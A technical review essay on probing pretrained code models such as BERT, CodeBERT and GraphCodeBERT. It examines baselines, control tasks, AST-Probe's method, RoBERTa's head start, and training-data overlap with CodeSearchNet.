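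Training on code made a difference here. With only 100 training samples, the probe on GraphCodeBERT was more accurate than the probe on BERT with 10,000. If ease of extraction is the standard, this is good evidence that GraphCodeBERT had learned something relevant to the label. But it may have learned only how Java's type names are spelled, so results on this label don't support the claim that it learned about types.

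### What INSPECT confirmed and changed

In *INSPECT*, Karmakar and Robbes (2023) expanded the suite to 15 tasks and eight code models, again with balanced Java samples, linear probes and BERT for comparison. They replaced AST tagging, partly because it had not tested whether a probe could handle keywords it had never seen. In the new keyword task, the probe might train on `int`, `double`, `char` and `boolean` and then have to place `float` and `short` in the same category, which a lookup table of the training keywords could not do.

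The table gives accuracy on eight of the tasks, with the lowest and highest scores among the code models.

| Task | Chance | BERT | Code models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category of unseen keywords and symbols | 10 | 54.0 | 60.8–79.2 |
| Code length | 20 | 81.3 | 75.2–88.5 |
| Misspelled type name | 50 | 89.9 | 88.8–95.9 |
| Two neighbouring tokens swapped | 50 | 51.4 | 50.1–71.2 |
| Identifier replaced with another | 50 | 54.6 | 50.5–71.0 |
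| Keyword replaced with a random one | 50 | 62.4 | 52.9–64.3 |
| Number of control structures | 10 | 31.8 | 26.8–39.5 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 10 | 34.6 | 25.1–39.5 |

On unseen keywords, every code model beat BERT, and the best was 25.2 points ahead, the largest gap in the suite. This fits the view that BERT's high score on node tags came largely from recognising tokens, though the comparison is not exact because the categories and data also changed. The task still tests knowledge of words more than syntax. `float` and `double` occur in similar places, so a model trained on code will give them similar vectors, and the code models did best on this task in their first layer.

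Two other tasks show how much the construction of a label matters. Both use small edits that a compiler would reject. When two letters in a type name were swapped, the probe on BERT detected the error with 89.9% accuracy. When two whole tokens were swapped, so that `int foo = 4;` became `int = foo 4;`, every word stayed intact and accuracy fell to 51.4%, close to chance. Probes on CodeBERT (71.2%) and GraphCodeBERT (69.4%) could partly detect the token swaps, while those on the other six code models scored between 50.1% and 54.8%.

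These six scores support the original explanation after all. Where a label does require knowledge of code, a linear probe could extract little of it from most of these models. BERT scored so well on some tasks because of surface cues, and it kept up on others because the code models were weak. Overall, BERT ranked above three of the eight code models, and most of the code models beat it on only seven of the 15 tasks. BERT's lead in predicting length was not stable, however. CodeBERT was 7.9 points behind it in 2021 but was now 1.5 points ahead.

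Karmakar and Robbes concluded that code models struggle with structure. The complexity scores are weak support for this because the best score for cyclomatic complexity, 39.5%, is the same as the best score for counting control structures. Karmakar and Robbes also noticed that the probes were much more accurate for zero than for any other count. The models may lack structural knowledge, or their hidden states may be a poor source of exact numbers.

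Length is another possible confounder, since longer methods tend to be more complex. Karmakar and Robbes tried to limit its influence by predicting exact classes instead of fitting a regression. They also pointed to PLBART, a model trained to restore corrupted code, which was among the best on length (86.7%) and the worst on cyclomatic complexity (25.1%). Length information alone therefore does not produce the best complexity scores. But a classifier can use length just as a regression can, and PLBART's result does not show where BERT's 34.6% came from. A baseline classifier given only the length of each method would have helped show whether length explains that score.

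### Baselines that already know the cue

Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code*, had built such comparisons into their suite by giving each of its eight tasks a simple baseline that was as strong as they could make it. Several of these baselines are linear classifiers that receive a bag of words, which contains the words of a snippet, weighted by frequency, without their order.

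| What the probe predicts | Baseline |
|---|---|
| A token's path from the root of the AST | The commonest path for that piece of a token |
| Depth of the whole AST | A regression on the number of tokens |
| Whether a bracket is the wrong one | The commonest answer for that type of bracket |
| Data-flow link between two tokens | A link if the tokens are the same, otherwise none |
| Whether a variable is declared at that point | Always "declared" |
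| The original name of a hidden variable | Bag of words |
| Which of ten sorting algorithms a program uses | Bag of words |
| Whether developers find the code readable | Bag of words |

A per-token lookup table and a regression on snippet length are harder to beat than chance because each uses a cue that might otherwise be mistaken for the model's knowledge. With 15 possible paths, random guessing is right about 7% of the time. A table of the most common path for each token does much better without any model, so only accuracy above the table's can be evidence of what the model knows. Likewise, longer snippets usually have deeper trees, so a regression on length shows how much of the score can be explained by length alone.

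The baseline for brackets accounts for a cue that the researchers introduced by replacing 30% of the brackets with wrong ones. Java code contains far more round brackets than square ones, so if the replacements are spread evenly over the types, a square bracket is more likely to be a replacement than a round one. A probe could exploit this difference without matching any brackets. The baseline also uses it, so the probe is credited only with accuracy above the baseline.

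Models trained on code clearly beat the baselines on the paths of tokens, tree depth, wrong brackets, declared variables and variable names. For declared variables, the probe on CodeT5, a model whose training included predicting identifiers, was wrong only 1.4% of the time. Karmakar and Robbes pointed out that always answering "declared" is right for about 90% of the examples, so this result is less impressive than a comparison with a coin toss suggests. The probe still makes far fewer errors than the constant answer, which is wrong about 10% of the time.

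On the sorting task, the probes did only about as well as the bag of words, probably because programmers reveal the algorithm in names such as `pivot` or `heap`. Most models also only matched the baseline on data flow. However, the paper exists in two versions, which share six tasks and report slightly different results. In the other version, Troshin and Chirkova list data flow among the properties that the models contain, and they replace the sorting task with 934 contest submissions that the probe has to classify as correct or incorrect.

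Training on code helped least on these submissions and on readability, where BERT did about as well as the code models. Both datasets are also small. Readability has 200 examples, and Troshin and Chirkova used one quarter to choose the best layer and averaged the results over the other three, which leaves 150 for testing. At error rates of 22 to 26%, sampling alone gives a margin of error of about seven points either way. For the 934 submissions the margin is about three points, and the probes on PLBART and CodeT5 had error rates between 22.5% and 26.8%. These differences are too small to rank the models, and a real advantage of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

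A strong baseline rules out only the cues its designer thought of. Troshin and Chirkova created the examples for declared variables by inserting a print statement somewhere after a declaration. If a closing brace ends the variable's block before the print statement, the variable is out of scope. A probe could do better than the constant answer by detecting a nearby closing brace, without tracking which block it closes. Balanced classes, the remedy in *INSPECT*, would prevent the constant answer from scoring 90% but would not remove this cue.

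*Structured but Silent* (2026), which studies language models rather than code models, adds a test set with misleading surface cues. Its probes predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 94.0%, and the best text-only classifier had 86.0%. On 220 requests with misleading wording, they scored 60.5% and 35.9%. The wider gap is evidence that the hidden states contained more information than the cues these classifiers could use. But the probe's accuracy still fell 33.5 points, so much of its ordinary score had depended on wording too.

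### Hiding the punctuation

Troshin and Chirkova also tested which parts of the code their results depended on. They repeated the probing with PLBART and BERT after replacing identifiers with `var1`, `var2` and so on, masking all keywords, or masking all punctuation. Masking keywords lowered performance only a little. Masking punctuation lowered it most on every task except variable naming, where replacing identifiers had a larger effect. Without punctuation, PLBART fell to about BERT's level or below it. TypeProbe later made renaming variables a central test.

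This suggests that much of PLBART's gain over BERT involved punctuation, but it does not show that PLBART used a shortcut. Braces define the scope of a variable in Java, and brackets and semicolons determine much of the syntax tree, so masking them removes evidence that a competent reader would use, along with any superficial cue.

The comparison with keywords is uneven as well. One of Troshin and Chirkova's own examples for declared variables shows this:

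```
int x = 0;
if (x == 0) {
    int y = x;
    System.out.println(y);
}
```

Of its 27 tokens, 14 are punctuation or operators and only three are keywords. Masking punctuation therefore removes far more of the input than masking keywords, and leaves a text quite unlike anything in the training data. A fairer test would mask equal numbers of tokens of each kind. Another test could check whether a probe detects scope or just a nearby brace, by keeping the punctuation and adding an empty block, `{ }`, just before the print statement. This would not change whether the variable is in scope, but it would change the output of a probe that relied on the brace.

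### Why a deeper probe does not settle the matter

Like Karmakar and Robbes, Troshin and Chirkova used linear probes. Because these might be too weak, they repeated the experiments using a three-layer MLP with 128 hidden units. The results were roughly the same on every task except data flow, where the MLP did much better.

The agreement shows that, on most tasks, the linear probe missed little that a modest non-linear one could find. It doesn't address the opposite concern, the capacity objection that the probe learned the task from its training labels, because two probes can agree when both have learned the same lookup. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe and MLP also agreed on the real tags, although the MLP could memorise far more random tags. To rule out memorising, Troshin and Chirkova would have needed control labels for both probes.

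Data flow, where the two probes disagree, is the task on which capacity matters most. The baseline there checks whether two tokens are the same, which is surprisingly hard for a linear probe. The probe receives the hidden states of both tokens, h_i and h_j, side by side and computes a score for a link of the form

s(i, j) = u · h_i + v · h_j + b.

Suppose each hidden state depended only on its token, and take two variables, `x` and `y`. Whatever weights the probe learns, the scores then satisfy

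s(x, x) + s(y, y) = s(x, y) + s(y, x).

The probe cannot score both matching pairs higher than both mismatched pairs, because the matching scores and the mismatched scores must have the same sum. It can recognise matches only if the model has already used context to mark repeated variables, whereas an MLP can learn to compare the two vectors itself.

The MLP's better result could therefore mean that the models encode data flow non-linearly, or that the probe learned to check whether two names match. Running the same MLP on the token vectors that enter the first layer would help separate these explanations. Those vectors contain no context, so any gain over the linear probe there would have to come from the MLP comparing the tokens itself.

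## AST-Probe: recovering whole syntax trees

Probes in the early test suites predicted one label at a time, and they could often do so from a single word. AST-Probe, introduced by Hernández López and colleagues, has the harder task of rebuilding a snippet's entire AST from a model's hidden states, so it must identify every node's name and the tokens that belong to it. On Python, GraphCodeBERT reached an F1 score of 0.755, where 1 means a perfect tree. RoBERTa, a transformer trained on English text, reached 0.684. How these scores should be interpreted as evidence of learned syntax depends on how the probe works and on what RoBERTa's training data contained.

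### Turning a tree into numbers

A classifier picks one label from a list, and no list could contain every possible tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, got around this for English by reading the tree from distances. Their probe learns a matrix B and computes, for the hidden states of words i and j,

distance²(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖².

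Training adjusts B to bring this number as close as possible to the number of steps between the two words in the sentence's tree. If the match were perfect for every pair, connecting each pair of words that are one step apart would reproduce the tree.

Code needs more than this, because the probe must also recover the inner nodes of the AST and their names. Hernández López and colleagues therefore convert the tree into three vectors, which a probe can predict and a short algorithm can convert back. The JavaScript statement `x = y;` shows how. Its tree is

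```
expression_statement
├── assignment_expression
│   ├── x
│   ├── =
│   └── y
└── ;
```

The first step makes the tree binary, so that every inner node has two children. `assignment_expression` has three, so the method inserts a placeholder, ∅, above the last two. A node with only one child, such as the `pass_statement` above Python's `pass`, merges with that child. The heights on the right are measured upwards from the leaves.

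```
expression_statement           3
├── assignment_expression      2
│   ├── x
│   └── ∅                      1
│       ├── =
│       └── y
└── ;
```

The second step writes this tree as three vectors. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, d contains the height of the lowest node above both, and c contains that node's name. For each single token, u contains the name of any node that merged with it. This gives

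d = (2, 1, 3)
c = (assignment_expression, ∅, expression_statement)
u = (empty, empty, empty, empty).

Hernández López and colleagues use the same d in their own small example. To rebuild the tree, the algorithm first splits the snippet at the largest number, the 3 between `y` and `;`. This split belongs to the top node, `expression_statement`. The next largest number is 2, so `assignment_expression` separates `x` from `= y`, and ∅ joins `=` and `y`. Deleting ∅ restores the original tree. The algorithm uses only the order of the numbers, so a prediction of (5.1, 0.4, 9.3) would produce the same tree.

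To predict d, c and u, the probe first multiplies each hidden state by a learned matrix that reduces it from 768 numbers to, for example, 128. It predicts d as the distance between the shortened vectors of two neighbouring tokens. For c, it combines the two vectors into one, takes the dot product with a learned vector for each possible name, and picks the name with the highest result. It predicts u in the same way from each token's own vector. Hernández López and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 functions in each of Python, JavaScript and Go, and tested it on another 4,000.

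### A strict score

To compare a rebuilt tree with the true one, Hernández López and colleagues break both into constituents. A constituent is a node's name together with the tokens beneath it, such as `assignment_expression` over `x = y`. In their worked example, the predicted tree has three constituents and the true tree has four, and two are in both. Precision is therefore 2/3 and recall 2/4, and the F1 score combines them:

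F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 2/4) / (2/3 + 2/4) = 0.57.

A single wrong number can lower F1 sharply. Suppose the probe predicts (2, 1, 1.5) for `x = y;` and gets every name right. The 2 is now the largest number, so the algorithm makes `assignment_expression` the top node and puts `expression_statement` over `= y ;`. Neither matches a true constituent, so F1 is 0 even though five of the six values in d and c are correct. A probe must therefore be right about most neighbouring pairs to reach an F1 of 0.755. F1 also does not rise in proportion to the number of correct predictions, so equal gains in F1 need not be equal gains in the syntax recovered.

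### How simple is the probe?

At 128 dimensions, the projection has 768 × 128 = 98,304 parameters, and each label adds 128 more. With 100 labels, the probe would have about 111,000 parameters, more than twice the 46,000 in Hewitt and Liang's linear probe for part-of-speech tags but about a tenth as many as their MLP. Hernández López and colleagues add an orthogonality constraint, which keeps the projection's directions at right angles to each other and fixes their length at 1. If the constraint held exactly, it would remove 8,256 of the probe's degrees of freedom, or about 8%.

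AST-Probe is simple in that it has no hidden layer, but it can compare two tokens, which an ordinary linear probe cannot. Squaring the distance produces a term that multiplies the two tokens' hidden states, whereas the linear probes that Troshin and Chirkova used for data flow could only add a score for each token. The algorithm that rebuilds the tree also helps by turning any list of numbers into a properly nested tree, so the probe never has to learn that nodes may not overlap.

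Parameter counts alone cannot show whether such a probe learns to parse by itself. That depends on how well it performs on hidden states in which training has not made the syntax easy to read.

### What the gap over the baselines excludes

Hernández López and colleagues ran the probe on two such inputs, the embedding layer alone and a network with randomly initialised layers.

| Input to the probe | F1 on Python | Difference from random layers |
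|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer alone | 0.357 | −0.014 |
| Randomly initialised layers | 0.371 | 0 |
| RoBERTa | 0.684 | +0.313 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.755 | +0.384 |

AST-Probe argues that this gap validates its probe. If the probe could parse code on its own, it would also recover syntax trees from the embedding layer or the random network, and it does not. Hewitt and Manning reasoned the same way about English. They wanted baselines that could not parse by themselves but had features useful for training a parser.

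The argument applies to a probe that can parse from any input. In principle, a probe could recover the whole tree from an untrained network that preserves the text, but this one, trained on 20,000 functions, recovers little of it. Training the model therefore made the tree easier to extract, so the tree counts as learned.

The gap is weaker evidence of what the training added. Each number in d describes two neighbouring tokens, and the height of their common node can often be guessed from nearby tokens. In JavaScript, for example, a semicolon followed by a name nearly always marks a boundary between statements. A model that only made each token's neighbours easy to read would therefore help the probe considerably, even if it didn't represent a tree.

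Hewitt and Manning measured how much such help contributes for English. Their score is the percentage of tree edges that the probe places correctly.

| Representation of English | Correct edges (%) |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors | 26.8 |
| A simple chain, each word joined to the next | 48.9 |
| Weighted average of word vectors, nearest words counting most | 51.7 |
| Word vectors passed through a random recurrent layer | 59.8 |
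| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The random recurrent layer more than doubled the score of the bare word vectors, while random layers in AST-Probe added only 0.014. The two scores measure different things, but the architecture probably explains much of the contrast. Even an untrained recurrent layer passes information from each word to the next. With the small random weights a transformer usually starts from, its attention spreads almost evenly over the whole snippet, so each token receives much the same blend. This makes the random transformer a weak baseline for a task that depends on neighbouring tokens, and part of the trained model's lead over it may reflect only access to those tokens.

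AST-Probe has no baseline like the chain or the weighted average. Either would be easy to add, and there is reason to expect them to do well on code. *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding* (2022) found that models trained on code did worse at identifying syntactic relationships than naive baselines based on keywords and fixed offsets between tokens.

Hernández López and colleagues also did not run a control task. Such a task could give each pair of neighbouring token types a fixed random height and name, then test how well the probe reproduces the resulting trees. The embedding layer's low score suggests that memorising word pairs would not help this probe much, because words should be easiest to recognise there. But a trained model's hidden states also reflect each token's context, and the probe might memorise a height for "colon at the end of a function header" as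 easily as for "colon". Only a control task on GraphCodeBERT's own hidden states would measure this kind of memorisation.

### Most of the gain was there before the training on code

RoBERTa is the most informative comparison in the study. Of the 0.384 that separates GraphCodeBERT from the random layers in Python, RoBERTa already has 0.313:

(0.684 − 0.371) / (0.755 − 0.371) = 0.313 / 0.384 = 0.82.

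The same calculation gives about four fifths for JavaScript and Go. The choice of baseline hardly matters, since subtracting the embedding layer baseline also gives 0.82 for Python.

The two models are also related. The model card of Microsoft's *CodeBERT-base* states that CodeBERT started from the weights of RoBERTa-base. *GraphCodeBERT* (2020) in turn took CodeBERT's weights as its starting point and trained them further on the same dataset, CodeSearchNet. The two best models in the study are thus later stages of RoBERTa. Four fifths of GraphCodeBERT's gain was in place before anyone trained this line of models on CodeSearchNet. (That dataset also supplied the code for the probe, but RoBERTa's own score cannot come from this overlap.)

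This does not show that models learn syntax better from text than from code, because the comparison credits the first training stage with everything that both stages could have taught. If a network trained from scratch on code also reached 0.75, we could equally attribute nearly the entire gain to code alone. Hernández López and colleagues did include one such model, CodeBERTa, and RoBERTa beat it in both Python and JavaScript. But according to the model card for Hugging Face's *CodeBERTa small v1*, it has only six layers and 84 million parameters, and was trained for five passes over about two million functions. RoBERTa-base has twice as many layers and was trained on far more data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of data from the effects of the amount of data and the size of the network.

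A fairer comparison would train the same architecture twice, once from scratch and once starting from RoBERTa's weights. Feng, Guo and colleagues trained such pairs in *CodeBERT* (2020), although they tested them on finding functions from English descriptions. They scored each model by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the correct function, so a perfect score is 1.

| Training before the search task | Score |
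|---|---|
| Code only, from scratch | 0.663 |
| RoBERTa, no further training on code | 0.697 |
| Code only, starting from RoBERTa | 0.726 |
| Final CodeBERT | 0.760 |

Here too, RoBERTa did better than a network trained from scratch on code alone, this time with the same architecture. But English queries favour a model that knows English, so the result doesn't show that RoBERTa would also do better on syntax. Running AST-Probe on the from-scratch network would show how much of the syntax tree a model can learn from code alone.

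### What RoBERTa had read

Calling RoBERTa a text-only model also assumes that its training data contained no code. Hernández López and colleagues list that data as BookCorpus and Wikipedia, but these make up only 16 of more than 160 gigabytes. *RoBERTa* (2019) describes five English-language corpora, and the others contain 76 gigabytes of news articles, 38 of web pages and 31 of stories. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020) explains that the web pages come from links shared on Reddit. Neither paper mentions source code when describing the corpora. But people share programming tutorials on Reddit, and Wikipedia's articles on algorithms contain code, so RoBERTa was very likely trained on some, though how much is unknown.

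If RoBERTa learned Python from such pages, its score is evidence of ordinary learning from code, just from less code. The other explanation is that what it learned from English carries over to Python. In both languages, brackets come in pairs and commas separate list items. Python also borrows `if`, `not`, `in` and `return` from English, and the word order in `if x not in items:` is nearly English. To fill in missing words, a model must know which words belong together, and this may give the probe much of what it needs to place the boundaries in a line of code.

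Nothing in English prose corresponds to a node name like `assignment_expression`, so the probe has to learn from its own 20,000 functions which patterns in RoBERTa's hidden states go with each name. To that extent, the probe itself maps general features of text to Python's grammar. Its results for GraphCodeBERT may depend on the same mapping.

The claim that the model learned Python's syntax from code is stronger than the claim that training made the tree easier to extract. Only the 0.071 by which GraphCodeBERT exceeds RoBERTa clearly supports the stronger claim, and even this difference could have other causes, since GraphCodeBERT also had more training in total and an additional objective based on data flow. However, the strict scoring may understate the improvement. Going from 0.684 to 0.755 means repairing errors in trees that are already mostly right, which could require knowledge of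 rarer constructions that English does not provide. Scores for each type of node would help show what training on code taught the model. For example, it might have improved the recovery of list comprehensions and decorators but hardly changed that of `if` statements.

### Does syntax occupy 64 to 128 dimensions?

Hernández López and colleagues also varied the size of the projection and got the best results with 64 to 128 dimensions, between a twelfth and a sixth of the 768 available. They conclude that each model encodes the syntax of programming languages in a "syntactic subspace" that takes up only a small part of its representation space.

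However, the scores fell again at higher dimensions, which should be impossible if more dimensions simply meant more information. Hernández López and colleagues attribute the fall to their orthogonality constraint. Suppose, for example, that hidden states consist of two numbers, where the first reflects syntax and the second reflects something irrelevant. One pair of neighbours, whose common node is low in the tree, differs by (1, 2), and another pair, whose common node is higher, differs by (2, 0).

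| Projection | Squared distance, low node | Squared distance, high node | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both numbers | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 | No |
| Keep only the first | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Keep both, shrink the second to a tenth | 1 + 0.04 = 1.04 | 4 | Yes |

Only a probe without the orthogonality constraint can take the third option, reducing a direction's weight. An orthogonal projection can only keep a direction or drop it. With all 768 dimensions, it can only rotate the hidden states, which leaves every distance unchanged, so the probe can no longer learn anything about d. The best size under the constraint is therefore the point at which another direction would add more noise than syntax, and it depends on the probe as much as on the model.

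Hewitt and Manning did not use the constraint, and their scores levelled off beyond 64 or 128 dimensions instead of falling. This supports the view that a few dozen directions are enough for most of what a distance probe can find. But all three models they examined needed about the same number of directions, although hidden states have 768 dimensions in one model and 1,024 in the others, so the number may depend on the task more than on the model. AST-Probe also uses one projection for both the heights and all the node names, so a different set of names could change the estimate.

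Even a reliable estimate would only show how many dimensions are enough to recover syntax, which might also be readable from the remaining dimensions. To test whether syntax is confined to the subspace, one could remove those 128 directions from the hidden states and train a new probe on what remains. If the score dropped to the level of the random layers, the term "subspace" would be accurate. The claim that models *use* this part of the space for syntax is causal, and the study has no experiment that tests it.

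### Objections to the linear assumption

In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) name AST-Probe among the studies that assumed a linear encoding without checking it. Their paper uses DirectProbe, which trains no classifier. It groups the labelled training examples into non-overlapping clusters, each with a single label, and assigns a new example to the nearest cluster. If there are as many clusters as labels, flat boundaries can separate the labels. More clusters than labels indicate a non-linear encoding.

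In one task, the label was the AST distance between a Python keyword and another token, from 2 to 6. On GraphCodeBERT's last layer, DirectProbe needed nine clusters for these five labels. Accuracy fell from 84% at distance 2 to 57% at distance 6. When the other token was always an identifier, such as a variable name, accuracy fell from 79% to 49%. Anand and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because these distances distinguish similar constructions. For example, the distance from `if` to `var1` is 2 in `if var1:` and 3 in `if var1 == var2:`.

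The extra clusters are not good evidence against AST-Probe. Anand and colleagues fed DirectProbe the difference between two hidden states. Suppose Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis held exactly, so that the squared length of this difference equalled distance in the tree. The differences for distance 2 would then lie on a sphere, those for distance 3 on a larger sphere around it, and so on. No flat boundary can separate a sphere from the one inside it, so DirectProbe could need many clusters even where a distance probe works perfectly. Also, four of the eight models needed exactly five clusters for distances between keywords and identifiers, although Anand and colleagues report far more clusters than labels for all models.

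Their finding about identifiers casts more doubt on the idea that models encode the "whole" tree. An F1 score averages over every node, so a probe could do well on the keywords and punctuation that frame a function while confusing the expressions inside. But the accuracies above come from the last layer, whereas AST-Probe found the most syntax in the middle layers. A closer comparison would need to match the layers, and Anand and colleagues report results for other layers in an appendix.

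Probes without a classifier also need controls. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses DirectProbe on the grounds that it eliminates any influence of classifier training. DirectProbe has no weights to train, but it still draws its clusters from labelled examples, and a cluster can form around one pair of tokens, such as `def` and an opening bracket, whose distance is nearly always the same. In two-dimensional plots, Anand and colleagues saw that hidden states grouped by token type more than by syntactic relation. Assigning a random label to each pair of token types would be as useful a control here as for AST-Probe.

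Wu and colleagues did improve the choice of models. They compared a transformer with a state space model, which processes text through learned filters instead of attention. The two models were similar in size and had the same training data, so neither had a head start like the one GraphCodeBERT got from RoBERTa. Before fine-tuning, the state space model encoded syntax better. After fine-tuning to infer types, it lost some of that syntactic information, mostly about relations between nearby tokens, where the transformer improved.

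The layers where syntax is easiest to find may also depend on the kind of model. Hernández López and colleagues tested models from 2019 to 2021, most of which fill in masked words. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) studied two newer code models and found that accuracy on AST labels was high in the early layers and recovered in the upper ones. The middle layers, where AST-Probe's scores peaked, better represented what the code does regardless of language. The paper's explanation is that a model that writes code must restore the syntax before it produces the next token. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different labels and probes, which could also account for the difference.

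### From a probe score to a working tool

Hernández López and colleagues left it to future work to test whether a model with a higher AST-Probe score also performs better on programming tasks. For English, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* that, across 32 transformers, the syntax that probes could extract did not predict how well the models did on targeted tests of grammar. Code would allow an even more direct test, because a parser can check every program a model writes. One could compare models' AST-Probe scores with the share of their outputs that contain syntax errors.

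*CoHalLo* nevertheless builds on the method, using it to find the lines in which generated code departs from what the user asked for. It fine-tunes a model to recognise faulty programs, then trains an AST-Probe on that model's hidden states and compares the rebuilt tree with the real one. Fine-tuning is meant to strengthen the features that matter for spotting faults and suppress the others, so the parts of the tree that can still be recovered should point to the faulty lines. The top-ranked line was faulty in 42.5% of cases, and at least one of the top ten was faulty in 83.3%.

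This reasoning assumes that every difference between the two trees reflects the model. But AST-Probe makes many errors on GraphCodeBERT even without such fine-tuning, so part of the tree may be missing because the probe failed to find it. Rare constructions are hard for a probe trained on few examples of them, and generated code may also tend to go wrong there. The ranking could then succeed because it favours unusual lines. Repeating the ranking with a probe trained on the model before fine-tuning would separate the two explanations, since the model has not yet learned anything about faults at that stage.

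## CodeSearchNet: probing on code the models have already seen

AST-Probe's clearest sign that training on code matters is that GraphCodeBERT scores about 0.07 higher than the text model RoBERTa on Python. But the test functions came from CodeSearchNet, which was in GraphCodeBERT's training data but not RoBERTa's. GraphCodeBERT's lead may therefore come from knowledge of Python, familiarity with these functions, or both.

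### What the dataset contains

Researchers at GitHub and Microsoft released CodeSearchNet in 2019 for work on code search, which means finding a function from an English description. In *Introducing the CodeSearchNet challenge* (2019), GitHub anticipated other uses, and probing became one of them.

*CodeSearchNet Challenge* (Husain, Wu and colleagues, 2019) takes its code from public GitHub repositories that are not forks, are used by at least one other project, and have a licence that allows redistribution. A parser split this code into 6,452,446 functions in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby, of which 2,326,976 have documentation. JavaScript has the most functions (1.86 million) and Ruby the fewest (164,048).

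Husain and colleagues further filtered the documented functions by removing those shorter than three lines, those with "test" in their names, constructors, and standard methods such as Java's `toString`. They also searched for near-duplicates and kept one copy of each.

The documented part therefore has almost no test code. Because every sample is a single function, the whole dataset also lacks imports, class definitions and scripts that run from top to bottom. If a function calls `self.cache.get(key)`, the sample does not show what kind of object `cache` is. The selection also favours libraries over beginners' exercises and finished applications, which other projects rarely depend on. The dataset contains no C, C++ or Rust, and no code written since 2019.

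### Trained on code, or trained on this code?

AST-Probe lists the training data of its models in an overview.

| Model | Training data as listed |
|---|---|
| CodeBERT | CodeSearchNet |
| GraphCodeBERT | CodeSearchNet, with data flow |
| CodeT5 | CodeSearchNet, plus code in C and C# |
| CodeBERTa | CodeSearchNet |
| RoBERTa | Books and Wikipedia |

All four code models had CodeSearchNet in their training data, and the text model did not. Comparing these models therefore cannot show whether a difference between the code models and the text model comes from training on code in general or on CodeSearchNet in particular. Separating the two would require a model trained on different code or a probe tested on different code. AST-Probe lists its coverage of only transformers and three languages among its limitations, but not the overlap between training and probing data.

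AST-Probe does not state which part of CodeSearchNet its 4,000 test functions per language came from. Hugging Face's *CodeSearchNet* page lists 1,880,853 documented functions for training, 89,154 for validation and 100,529 for testing. If AST-Probe sampled at random from all three parts, and the models' developers trained only on the training part, the models had already seen about 91% of the test functions.

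### How each problem moves a score

A probe's test set may contain near-copies of functions from the probe's own training set. Suppose 20% of the test functions have such a copy. The probe scores 95% on these and 70% on fresh code, so the researcher reports

0.20 × 95 + 0.80 × 70 = 19 + 56 = 75%.

The copies add five points, and the claim that the property is decodable on *unseen* code depends on the 70% score. An untrained network would benefit from the copies too. It might score 90% on the copied functions and 40% on the others, for 50% overall.

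Overlap between the probe's data and the model's training data affects only the code model's score, because an untrained network has no training data. In the last row of this invented example, training on the test functions raises the code model's score by five points.

| Test functions | Code model | Untrained network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fresh | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| A fifth copied in the probe's training set | 75 | 50 | 25 |
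| All in the code model's training data | 75 | 40 | 35 |

The code model scores 75% in both of the lower rows, but copies in the probe's data narrow its gap with the random model, while overlap with the code model's training data widens it. Researchers also expect a wider gap when a model has learned syntax, so a random-model baseline cannot expose this overlap. The model would still have learned the property in the sense that training made it easier to extract, but the improvement might be limited to functions the model was trained on.

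An unrepresentative sample does not necessarily inflate results. The 70% figure may be right for documented library functions but too high or too low for test code or data analysis scripts, and no control on the same sample can reveal the difference.

### Copies within a dataset

*The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) measured near-duplicates in ten code datasets. The paper's tool collects the names and literal values in each file, then divides the number that two files share by the number that occur in either. Two files count as duplicates if this ratio is both above 0.8 when each distinct item is counted once and above 0.7 when repeats are included. The datasets' creators had all tried to remove exact copies, yet duplicates still made up between 4.7% and 68.7% of the samples.

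Allamanis then trained a small language model on JavaScript files that included duplicates, and tested it with and without the test files that had copies in the training set. It predicted 55.1% of tokens correctly with those files and 49.1% without them. For names alone, accuracy fell from 17.7% to 8.6%. The effect grew as he enlarged the model.

None of these results come from probes, but a probe is also trained on one set of code and tested on another. A larger probe would probably gain more from copies, just as it gains more on a control task. Predictions of names suffered most because rare words are hard to predict without a copy, so a probe for variable names is at greater risk than one for node tags. Allamanis recommends adding a baseline that only memorises, such as nearest neighbours. For a probe, this baseline would give each test token the label of the training token with the most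 similar hidden state.

Husain and colleagues used his method on CodeSearchNet, so this problem should be smaller there than in most of the ten datasets. But the method compares names, and a syntax probe depends on structure. These two functions have identical syntax trees:

```
def add(items):
    s = 0
    for x in items:
        s += x
    return s

def total(prices):
    t = 0
    for p in prices:
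        t += p
    return t
```

The two functions share only one of nine names and literals, the `0`, so their ratio is 0.11. The tool would keep both, and it ignores files with fewer than 20 such tokens anyway. For AST-Probe, though, the second function is nearly a copy of the first. Removing duplicates for a syntax probe would mean comparing trees as well as names. But patterns like this loop are common in ordinary code, and removing them all would leave an unrepresentative sample.

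### Copies in the model's training data

AST-Probe's first author, Hernández López, later studied this overlap with Chen and colleagues in *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024). They searched for CodeSearchNet functions in five datasets that researchers use to fine-tune and test code models. They found near-duplicates for 22.82% of the samples in CodeTrans, 15.01% in Python-150, 13.76% in TL-CodeSum, and less than 5% in the other two.

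Hernández López and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch to measure the effect of overlap between pretraining and task data. Both models in a pair trained on about 129,000 CodeSearchNet functions, of which 100,000 were the same. The remaining 29,000 were functions that overlap with the task datasets for the "leaky" model and unrelated functions for the clean model. After fine-tuning both models on a task, the researchers compared their scores, which run from 0 to 100, on the overlapping test samples only.

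| Task | Full fine-tuning: leaky | Full fine-tuning: clean | Prefix tuning: leaky | Prefix tuning: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Java to C# | 87.56 | 87.41 | 70.02 | 58.77 |
| Describing Python code | 19.23 | 19.06 | 17.21 | 16.02 |
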